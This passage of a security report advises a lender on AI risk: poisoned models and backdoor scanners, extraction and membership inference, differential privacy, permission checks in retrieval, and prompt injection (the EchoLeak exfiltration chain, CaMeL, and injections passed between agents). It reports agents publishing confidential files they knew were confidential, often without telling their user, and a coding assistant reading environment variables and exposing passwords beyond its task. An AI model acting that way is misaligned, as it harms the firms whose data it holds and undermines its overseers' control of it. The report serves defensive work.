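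The supplier couldn't tell whether the report concerned it without knowing its sources, and if it had no dates, it would have to suspect every model that used the site. A hash of each page also helps, because the website may have changed since and the supplier may hold several copies under different names.

Provenance records don't reveal poisoned data that nobody has reported, but they cost little compared with retraining, which for a large model may be too expensive to repeat for every suspicion. A customer can't keep the records or retrain the model for the supplier, so the lender should ask before buying whether the records exist and how quickly the supplier could search them.

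### How well backdoor detection works

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, against 58.3% for the clean model. ETSI requires firms to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. Re-running them is a good way to catch a wrong or damaged file, but a model with a well-made backdoor would pass.

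Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, looks for the trigger itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and poisoned models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model, picks out suspicious phrases and measures how strongly each one changes the model's behaviour. Microsoft tested it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms.

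The scanner needs the model's files, so the lender could run it on the payslip reader but not on the assistant's model. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may also struggle when there is no fixed trigger phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responded to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

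In July, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) reported a broader test in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters and concluded that no method reliably finds every backdoor. Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically never found the planted one. Testing a long list of candidate words found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A defender would have to guess the trigger to include it, which is plausible for a single common word but hopeless for a long phrase.

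Another approach compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of clean ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this method flagged every backdoor in its experiments. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, which differed only in how fast they had learned. A correction removed both false alarms, although for one family of models the alarm threshold was based on a single clean example.

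A scan is therefore worth running on any model the lender downloads, and an alarm is a good reason to reject it. A clean result is a much weaker reason to accept it, especially if an attacker has tested the backdoor on the same scanner. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to limit and check what a model does in use. The lender could compare each income figure from the payslip reader with the applicant's bank statements and send large differences to a loan officer. That check would catch a doubled income whether the cause was poisoning or a poorly scanned payslip.

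### Who should see the parts list

A published parts list lets customers find out which of their systems contain a faulty component, but it also helps attackers work out which known flaws to try. This concern is realistic, since CodeWall's agent found Lilli's open interfaces through public documentation.

The extra risk from a parts list depends on the attack. The LiteLLM attacker didn't need one, because the malware reached everyone who installed the release. A list is more useful to an attacker who has already chosen a target, but it mostly saves him time, since he could test for the same flaws one by one. A list also mainly saves customers time. If an attacker tries stolen logins within five hours, a customer who has to ask the supplier and wait two days for an answer will be too late.

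The supplier can resolve much of this conflict by giving customers and auditors the list in advance, under a confidentiality agreement. ETSI similarly recommends that developers share documentation with the operators and data custodians who depend on it, but does not ask developers to publish it. The payslip reader's supplier could send the lender a signed list with every release, and the lender's security team could search it as soon as a warning appeared.

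Confidential sharing also has drawbacks. Independent researchers can't check the list for dangerous components, and a supplier with 500 customers should expect the list to leak eventually, so it must fix known flaws as quickly as if the list were public. When a serious flaw appears, the supplier can publish which versions of its product are affected and keep the rest of the list confidential. Open-source projects have less to decide, because anyone can already read their dependencies in the code.

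## Keeping confidential data out of the model and out of its answers

A model that passes every check on its origin can still give confidential data to the wrong person. The risk depends mostly on an early design choice between training the model on the confidential data and keeping the data in a store, from which the system retrieves the relevant parts for each request.

### Training or retrieval

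The lender could build its staff assistant by fine-tuning a language model on its 200,000 internal documents or by retrieving passages from them to answer each question. With fine-tuning, the documents' contents would influence the weights, which all 2,000 employees would share. No permission setting could give an HR manager the benefit of the personnel files while keeping them from a clerk. With retrieval, a program can check who is asking before it gives the model any passages, and a document that the lender removes from the store stops appearing in answers.

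Removing a record from a trained model is much harder. Retraining without the record works, but it may cost too much to repeat for every deletion request. Further training on other text often makes a record harder to extract without deleting it. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six language models on names and e-mail addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron, then on unrelated text, after which the models produced fewer of the addresses. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned the models on the models' own guesses, without supplying any real addresses, and the share of addresses recovered rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. A matched model that had never seen the addresses showed no gain. Recovery was much weaker after the researchers applied a method designed to make a model unlearn particular data. Such methods therefore help, but using one doesn't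 prove that the data are gone.

Commercial models have the same weakness. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training data.

The lender should therefore use retrieval for the assistant. If it also fine-tunes the model, for instance to teach it a house style, it should use examples without confidential data. The credit-scoring model has to be trained on confidential data, because it can learn to predict repayment only from past loans.

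### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a training example when it has learned details of that example as well as the general pattern. Extraction means getting those details out by querying the model. Memorised data can't always be extracted, and how often an example is repeated in the training data makes a large difference to whether it can be.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured that difference in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four small models on about 83,000 examples, into which they had mixed 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the text just before an address or number and checked whether it produced the rest.

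With ten copies in the training data, the researchers extracted 64% of the values from Llama 3.2 and 88% from Gemma 2. They extracted almost none from Gemma 3 at ten copies, but 62% at 50. To rule out that some values were easier to learn, they also followed the same 50 values through repeated training of Gemma 2. They extracted none after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten.

Business records can easily contain around fifty copies of a personal detail, or many more. A customer who receives a monthly statement for four years appears in 48 of them, and an employee's phone number may be at the bottom of thousands of e-mails. Removing duplicates and replacing phone numbers with placeholders before training is therefore worthwhile, and it takes little effort. These steps don't guarantee protection, since the models in the study had only one to two billion parameters and larger models tend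 to memorise more. The attack was also simple, and a more persistent attacker might extract more.

### Membership inference

An attacker can learn confidential information without extracting any text. In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's details and tries to find out whether her record was in the training data. If her record was used to train the lender's scoring model, she once borrowed from the lender. If a firm had trained a model only on customers who defaulted, the disclosure would be much worse, because it would reveal that she had defaulted.

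Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, half of whom are in the training data, and can choose between two methods:

| | Members he names | Non-members he names | Overall accuracy | Share of named people who are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Method B | 250 | 5 | 52% | 98% |

Method A is more accurate overall, but the attacker can't rely on its result for any particular person. Method B is barely better than chance overall, yet it exposes 250 borrowers with near certainty. The useful measure is therefore the true-positive rate (the share of members the attacker identifies) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members he wrongly identifies as members). Method B has a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

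*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) proposed this standard and found that most earlier attacks did badly on it. In the paper's own attack, the attacker trains many models, some with the record in question and some without, then checks which group the target model resembles in how well it predicts the record. At low false-positive rates, this attack was ten times as powerful as earlier ones. It is hard to use on large language models because it requires training so many of them, but attacks keep improving. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a gain of more than 25% in the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates.

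A firm should test for extraction separately from membership. Noor and colleagues tried to use a recent membership score to predict which of their planted values they could extract. The predictions scored only 0.544 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A low membership score for a customer's record therefore doesn't show that her phone number can't be extracted.

### Differential privacy

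Passing today's attacks is no guarantee against tomorrow's. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit that holds for any attack, including one that nobody has invented yet. A randomised training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including or removing one person's record must barely change the probability that training produces any particular model. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the probabilities may differ, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) allows a tiny chance that the limit fails.

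To make a neural network differentially private, developers usually change how training updates its weights. Normally, the training program calculates how each example would change the weights and applies the average. With differential privacy, it first caps the size of each example's contribution so that no example can have a large effect. It then adds random noise to hide whether any particular example was in the training data.

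The definition translates directly into a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "yes, she was in the data". If she wasn't, the probability of a yes is his false-positive rate. If she was, it is his true-positive rate. So:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2 (e^ε ≈ 7.39) and negligible δ, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives can identify at most about 7.4% of the members.

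A second limit follows from swapping D and D′ and looking at the cases in which the attacker answers "no". The true-positive rate can't exceed 1 − e^−ε × (1 − false-positive rate), again ignoring δ. Whichever limit is lower applies:

| ε | Most members identifiable at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

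At ε = 5 or above, the guarantee rules out very little at a 1% false positive rate. Such a model may still resist real attacks well. Noor and colleagues retrained their four models with ε = 5 and extracted none of the planted values, even those with 50 copies. But this result covers only the attacks they tried, and the guarantee itself would have allowed a much worse outcome.

Even a small ε leaves some risk. If half the people on an attacker's list are members and the attacker does as well as ε = 2 allows, about 88% of the people he names are members, though the guarantee keeps that group small.

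The lender should treat all of a borrower's loans as one record. If the guarantee covers only one loan at a time, the effective ε for a borrower with ten loans is ten times as large. The lender can then publish ε without helping an attacker, because the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method.

### What differential privacy costs

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). They prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some. The price was a large drop in ability, as these scores (in per cent) show:

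| Test | VaultGemma (2025) | Gemma 3, same size, no differential privacy | GPT-2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 3 somewhat overstates how much private training reduces usefulness, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

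VaultGemma's privacy guarantee also covers only its original training data. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, they extracted 46% of the values that appeared 50 times. A firm that starts from a private model and fine-tunes it on customer records needs to protect the fine-tuning step too.

Private fine-tuning also reduces accuracy. In the same study, ε = 5 lowered Gemma 2's score from 87% to 74% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 3.2 fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma from 54% to 32%, about the same as guessing among the three possible answers. Limiting each example's contribution without adding noise had almost no effect on accuracy, but it only delayed extraction. With 50 copies, the researchers still extracted every planted value from Llama 3.2.

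Private training can also make models state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with six billion parameters on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. On AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so training at ε = 8 did not improve its accuracy. The private model tended to replace rare facts with wrong ones rather than omit them. The standard measure of how well a model predicts text didn't reveal the problem.

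None of these studies included a credit-scoring model, which is far smaller and works with figures instead of text, so the lender has to measure how much accuracy its own model would lose. It could train versions at several values of ε, count how many good applicants each one rejects and how many bad loans it approves, and check whether the errors fall mainly on small groups of borrowers. If the errors are unacceptable, the lender can limit how often one customer may query the model and return a decision instead of an exact score, which gives an attacker less information. The reasons sent to applicants can also leak information, so the lender needs to limit those too.

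### Checking permissions before the search

Retrieval avoids most of these drawbacks if the search enforces permissions. A search engine ranks passages by how well they match the question, regardless of who may read them. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) simulated three departments sharing one document store and had users ask for other departments' documents. These attempts returned forbidden text 98% to 100% of the time without permission checks, and never with them.

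The assistant finds more documents the clerk can use if it applies access permissions before searching rather than after. Suppose a clerk may read 5,000 of the lender's 200,000 documents, or 2.5%. If the assistant finds the 20 best matches and then removes the forbidden ones, 20 × 0.025 = 0.5 documents remain on average, assuming that relevant documents are spread evenly. About 60% of searches leave nothing. The assistant would have to fetch the top 800 matches to end up with 20 on average. If it searches only the clerk's 5,000 documents, it gets the best 20 without fetching extra documents.

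Real questions are usually less extreme, because clerks mostly ask about their own work. But Arceo and Narsing found the same effect in an artificial test that fetched five times as many passages as it needed and filtered them afterwards. The search found all the relevant passages the user was allowed to see when the store held 100 passages, but only 0.2% of them when it held 50,000. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoided this problem, and the whole permission check added about 19 milliseconds to a request that took seconds.

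Filtering afterwards is also less secure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the store has by then already released the forbidden passage, so one faulty filter is enough to let it reach the model. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies, cites an experiment in which filtering afterwards exposed forbidden passages in 86% of queries. A filter that works perfectly can still keep such passages from the user, as it did in Arceo and Narsing's tests, but filters have bugs. When *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated typical bugs in application code, 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked another customer's data, whereas none did when the database itself enforced the rules. At 0.2%, an assistant that handles 5,000 questions a day would leak data ten times a day.

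The ranking of search results can leak information even if the text doesn't. If a clerk searches for "redundancies in Leeds" and the assistant replies that it has hidden 20 results, she can infer that restricted documents on the subject exist. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) therefore has the program use only labels and document numbers to decide permissions before it fetches any content.

Buying a database with built-in permissions may not be enough, because many such databases search everything and then remove forbidden results internally. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) demonstrates attacks that recover hidden data from such systems. In the popular search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, relevance scores revealed hidden text. The lender should keep its most sensitive documents, such as personnel files, in a separate index that ordinary searches never touch.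 This requires some duplication, so it wouldn't suit every department's files.

A language model should not decide who has permission to see data. *ARBITER* (2025), an AI-based filter for this purpose, was right 85% of the time, and according to Liu and colleagues a simple fixed filter did better. Agents also overlook restrictions when nobody reminds them. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in simulated companies, agents with a checklist of what to verify handled 97% to 100% of tasks with restricted data correctly. Without the checklist, they often opened a restricted record before realising it was restricted.

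Filtering the answers is no substitute either. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any phrase of eight or more words copied from a protected document. It stopped all long verbatim copying, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the last answer, still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from one model. Adding noise to the search protects individual passages but can make retrieval pointless. In *ScoreShield* (2026), one model answered 39% of questions correctly with differentially private search scores at ε = 1, compared with 55% with ordinary retrieval and a baseline of 46%.

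### Stale permissions, open folders and shared caches

Even a correct filter fails if the permissions it checks are out of date. Search systems usually cut documents into short passages and store a copy of the permissions with each one. If the lender changes who may read 3,000 personnel files, and each file has ten passages, it has to update 30,000 labels. If it updates labels only at night, an employee who moves from HR to marketing on Monday morning can still get answers from personnel files until Tuesday.

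The lender can shorten that gap by labelling each passage with a group, such as "HR", and looking up who belongs to the group when a request arrives. When an employee moves, the lender then updates only one entry. After the search, the assistant can also check in the original document system whether the employee may still open each of the 20 documents it found. This second filter is useful here because it backs up the earlier one instead of replacing it.

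Permissions can also be up to date but too generous. An employee may have saved a salary spreadsheet years ago in a folder open to all staff, where it went unnoticed because nobody knew where to look. The assistant will find it as soon as someone asks what managers earn. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval, warns that people often put sensitive information in files without realising that a search system will later index them. Before switching the assistant on, the lender should list every folder that all staff can read, ask each folder's owner to confirm that this access is intended, and leave unconfirmed folders out of the index. The lender can then search for words such as "salary" and "diagnosis" from an ordinary clerk's account.

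Caches, which store earlier answers to save time and money, can bypass the filter. Suppose an HR manager asks about redundancies in Leeds and the assistant saves the answer under the text of the question. When a clerk asks the same question, the assistant returns the saved answer without searching, so it never checks her permissions. If a supplier runs one assistant for several lenders with a shared cache, one lender's staff could receive another's data. The cache must therefore store each answer under the customer and the user's permissions as well as the question, and delete it when those permissions change. Arceo and Narsing warn of similar leaks through saved tool results and long conversations, and recommend rechecking permissions at every turn.

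### Text recovered from embeddings

To search by meaning, a retrieval system converts each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for passages with similar content. These lists look meaningless to people, so firms sometimes protect them less carefully than the documents. But an attacker who steals an embedding can use a program trained to turn it back into approximate text. The program generates a candidate text, computes its embedding, compares that with the stolen one and revises the text, repeating these steps to get closer to the original.

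In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) used this method on embeddings that users had deleted. Many databases only mark a deleted entry so that searches skip it, and leave the embedding on disk. From the deleted embeddings of 98 Wikipedia biographies, the researchers recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the locations. The attack requires access to the raw files or a backup. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand, though the researchers expect an attack program trained on medical text would do better.

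This weakens the main advantage of retrieval, because deleting a document removes it from answers but may not remove it from the disk. When a former employee asks the lender to erase her file, the lender has to delete the document, its embeddings, the cached answers that used it and, eventually, the backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key to delete a record. This reduced recovery of deleted records to zero, and deleting 500 records took 2.5 milliseconds. The key must be permanently erased, but ordinary deletion from a common type of database left it recoverable. Rebuilding the index from the remaining documents is slower but avoids managing keys.

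### Leaks without an attacker

Permission checks control what the assistant may read for an employee, but not what it does with the text afterwards. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in a document, but agents also leak data when no one involved intends harm.

The data-security company Cyberhaven gave AI agents an ordinary marketing task, which was to write and publish a report on six months of product performance. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes the test. The agents ran on five different models and could read internal documents, including board papers and customer data marked as confidential. They made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs. Agents on three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did so in 57 of 60 runs, and agents on the other two models did so in 30 of 40. In 16 of the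 57, the agents published entire confidential files. They had often recognised that the material was confidential and published it anyway.

Asking a person for approval didn't help much. The simulated user told any agent that asked to use its own judgement, which is a weak safeguard but probably how a busy employee would respond. In 69 of the 87 leaks, the agent never mentioned the confidential material to the user. In 54, it published before the user replied.

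Cyberhaven sells products meant to prevent such leaks, so it benefits from an alarming result. It did not include its own agent-security product in the test. An automated system classified the outcomes, and people reviewed 29 runs. They confirmed a leak in all 29 but agreed with the exact classification in 26. The test covered one task in one invented company, so 87% is not an estimate of how often agents leak in general.

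Other tests suggest the problem is real but smaller in more varied work. LeadDev, a site for software managers, reports on CI-Work, a set of 125 simulated office tasks such as reporting to a boss or writing to an outside partner. Agents had to use the relevant information and leave out sensitive material stored nearby. Leading models broke the privacy rules in 16% to 51% of cases. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint exercise that government institutes in Singapore and South Korea finished in January. They tested agents for leaks in 12 everyday tasks, again without an attacker, and looked for failures such as not noticing that data are sensitive, misjudging the audience and sharing more than the task requires.

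Written rules alone won't prevent these failures. In a survey by the security vendor BlackFog, 47% of security leaders said an AI tool had exposed sensitive data at their organisation, and 77% of the incidents involved a tool the company had approved. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure*, adds that 98% had a policy on AI use, and that 35% had written rules on what staff may not enter into prompts but no technical means of enforcing them.

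The lender should treat reading and publishing as separate permissions. An assistant drafting a board report needs access to the board papers, but it doesn't need the ability to send anything outside the company during that task. If it must send something, the e-mail program can hold the message until an employee has seen the actual text, recipients and attachments. A summary written by the assistant isn't enough, because it could omit what the employee needs to check.

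### Keeping credentials away from the model

Passwords and digital keys are the most damaging data to leak, since each one opens another system. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak*, reports that when an AI coding assistant couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, it read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings shared by programs that often include passwords. It exposed live passwords, and it had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

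Telling an assistant not to reveal passwords is a weak defence. A model can't leak a password that it has never received, so the lender should put a separate program, often called a broker, between the assistant and its tools:

1. The assistant asks the broker to send an e-mail and supplies the recipient and the text, but no password.
2. The broker checks which employee the assistant is working for and whether that employee may send this message.
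3. The broker adds the key for the e-mail system and sends the message.
4. The assistant receives a confirmation from which the broker has removed any keys.

The second step matters because many agents use their own login for every task. If the assistant's login can read all 200,000 documents, a clerk can reach all of them through the assistant, whatever her own permissions are. The broker should instead use the employee's permissions, with keys that expire after a few minutes.

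The computer that runs the assistant also has to have no passwords stored on it, including in environment variables, configuration files and old logs. Developers often leave them there for convenience, so the lender should scan for them before each release and change any passwords it finds. Deleting an exposed password from a file is not enough, as the LiteLLM case showed.

A broker is as attractive a target as LiteLLM, because it holds the keys to every tool. The lender should give the broker as few keys as possible, limit each key to one task, and run the broker on a separate machine that the assistant can send requests to but can't log in to.

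## Stopping hostile text from steering the system

The agents in Cyberhaven's test leaked data although nobody was attacking them. An attacker can cause the same kind of leak by writing text that an assistant will later read, for example in a supplier's PDF. If the model mistakes part of that text for an instruction, the result is a prompt injection. The attacker needs no login, and the attack can work even if the software around the model has no bugs.

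### Why models confuse data with instructions

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection, the flaw that let CodeWall into Lilli's database. The program sends the database a command with blanks and sends the values for those blanks separately, so the database never runs those values as commands.

Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. The lender's assistant receives its system prompt, the employee's request and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. A developer can add a line explaining that the following passage is only data, but the model processes that line as more text in the same sequence. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection. David C wrote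 the article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, because many experienced web developers assume the two problems are alike.

The article compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that whoever writes the text a model reads can use every tool the model can, and work out the worst that could happen. If the business can't tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

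### How EchoLeak got data out of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their e-mail and files, much like the lender's assistant. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that a single e-mail from outside could make Copilot send confidential data to the sender, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. It became public on 11 June under the name EchoLeak and the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, traced the path of the data and the controls along it:

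| Stage | Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's e-mail arrives in the employee's mailbox | A filter for suspected prompt injections | The text looked like a normal business request to a person |
| The employee asks a question, and Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with internal files | None that kept outside text apart from internal text | |
| Copilot's answer includes an image link with confidential data in its address | A program that removes outside links | It missed a less common way of writing links |
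| The chat window loads the image automatically, which sends the address out | A list of approved websites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list could pass requests on to other sites |

Three of the four stages had a control meant to recognise something suspicious. A defender could have repaired all three and still been exposed to the next unusual phrasing or link format. The second stage is different because a designer could have prevented an outsider's e-mail and confidential files from entering the same prompt. Reddy and Gujral recommend this separation, and mention that Microsoft has reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations.

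Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own network. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot that leaked data through a link the employee had to click and that Microsoft fixed in July 2024.

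### Three ingredients

EchoLeak needed text from an outsider, access to confidential data and a way to send data out. Therefore, no single process should combine untrusted input, confidential data and the ability to send data out or change something. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the final step.

The lender's assistant combines them by default, because it reads suppliers' files and internal documents and can send e-mail. Few tasks need everything at once, though, so the lender can give the assistant different permissions for different tasks:

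| Task | Outside text | Confidential documents | Sending or changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a supplier's brochure | Yes | No | No |
| Answer a question about a personnel file and e-mail the answer to a colleague in HR | No | Yes, those the employee may read | Yes |
| Compare a supplier's offer with the current contract and reply | Yes | Yes | Only after an employee approves the text and the recipient |

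An ordinary program has to choose the row, because a model that has read hostile text could choose wrongly. The program can use a label that the lender attaches to each document on arrival to record whether it came from outside. The restriction should last for the whole conversation, because a supplier's text stays in the model's input after the employee has moved on to another question. The labels' weak point is that an internal memo looks trustworthy even if an employee has pasted part of a supplier's e-mail into it.

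David C passes on a shorter version of the rule from a discussion between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier can't open the lender's personnel files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it reads the supplier's PDF.

Besides e-mail, the assistant could leak data through routes that are easy to overlook, such as a ticket that a supplier can read, a web search whose wording contains the data, or an image in an answer, as in EchoLeak. The lender's chat window should not load outside images and should show links as plain text. Amazon similarly stopped its business assistant, Amazon Q, from displaying links after a researcher found that they could leak data.

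Hostile text can still do harm when the assistant has no access to confidential data. An injected instruction could make it open 500 false tickets, so the ticketing tool needs an hourly limit. Even an assistant with no tools could be made to give a false account number for a supplier, so the lender should confirm changes to bank details by phone, using a number it already has.

### Filters and trained resistance

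Filters scan text for injected instructions before the model reads it, or check for suspicious actions afterwards. Developers also train models to ignore instructions that appear in documents. Both methods take little effort for the firm that uses the model and have almost no effect on ordinary work. The best models have become much better at resisting injected instructions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September and had a successor by November, includes results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. The test uses 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 after one attempt and a 1.0% chance after 15. Among models from other companies, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Nearly all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it was operating a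 computer through its screen. In scenarios where it used tools such as e-mail, which most closely match the lender's assistant, the rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%.

These figures depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5. In the September system card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%. When an automated attacker refined its methods on a set of coding scenarios, 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 2.05% with Anthropic's additional filters.

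A low success rate also gives less protection when an attack is easy to repeat. Suppose a hostile e-mail reaches all 2,000 of the lender's employees, and each assistant that reads it has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying. The chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The true figure is lower because the chances are not independent, as an e-mail that fails once will probably fail again on the same model. But the attacker can send a differently worded e-mail the next day.

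Firms can't assume that a newer or more expensive model is safer. Simula, a Norwegian research centre, analysed Anthropic's documentation and found that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested 15 models against eight attack scenarios. Some refused every attack, but the most expensive refused half and another refused only 38%. Resistance also depends on how an attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes its successor, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust".

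Neither method is guaranteed to stop the next attack. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Both methods also leave auditors little to inspect. A filter can record a score for each text, but the score doesn't show why the text passed. When a model ignores an instruction, there may be no record that it made a decision.

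### Plans made before the model reads untrusted text

Deciding on the steps first is more reliable. CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, does this with two language models. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison.

Suppose an employee asks the lender's assistant to summarise a supplier's offer and send the summary to Priya in purchasing. The planning model sees only this request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program:

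1. Fetch the offer.
2. Have the second model summarise it.
3. E-mail the summary to Priya.

An ordinary interpreter, the software that runs the program, then carries out the steps. The second model reads the offer but has no tools, and the planning model never receives the offer or the summary. A hostile sentence in the PDF can distort the summary, but it can't add a fourth step that e-mails a contract to a stranger. If the program contains alternatives, such as a different recipient for offers above €50,000, the text can influence which one runs but can't create a new one.

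This design makes the assistant less flexible. It can't carry out a request like "deal with whatever this supplier wants", because the steps depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. The lender also has to document the format of each tool's results in advance, or the planning model can't write a program that uses them.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured in October how CaMeL affected performance on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, which a coordinating agent divided among four specialised agents. With CaMeL, GPT-5.5 completed 82.1% of the tasks instead of 87.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 64.3% to 20.5%. Most failures occurred because the program had already started when it became clear that another step was needed. Sometimes an agent couldn't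 find the requested data and returned figures for a different period, and the program carried on as if they were correct.

In a separate test with planted attacks, CaMeL reduced the attacks' average success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so for a business that already uses a strong model, the main reason to add CaMeL would be protection against attacks not in the test.

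All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent copied the retrieved text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the entire request as the user's words, so it also e-mailed the applicants' data to an outside address. When the researchers made the agents pass instructions and data separately, no attack succeeded, but the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer maintenance tasks on average. If the lender connects its assistant to a supplier's ticketing agent, it should ask whether the two agents also pass instructions and data separately.

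### Tracking where each value came from

A fixed plan can still send data to the wrong place. If an employee asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in a supplier's latest e-mail, every step is legitimate, but the address may belong to an attacker.

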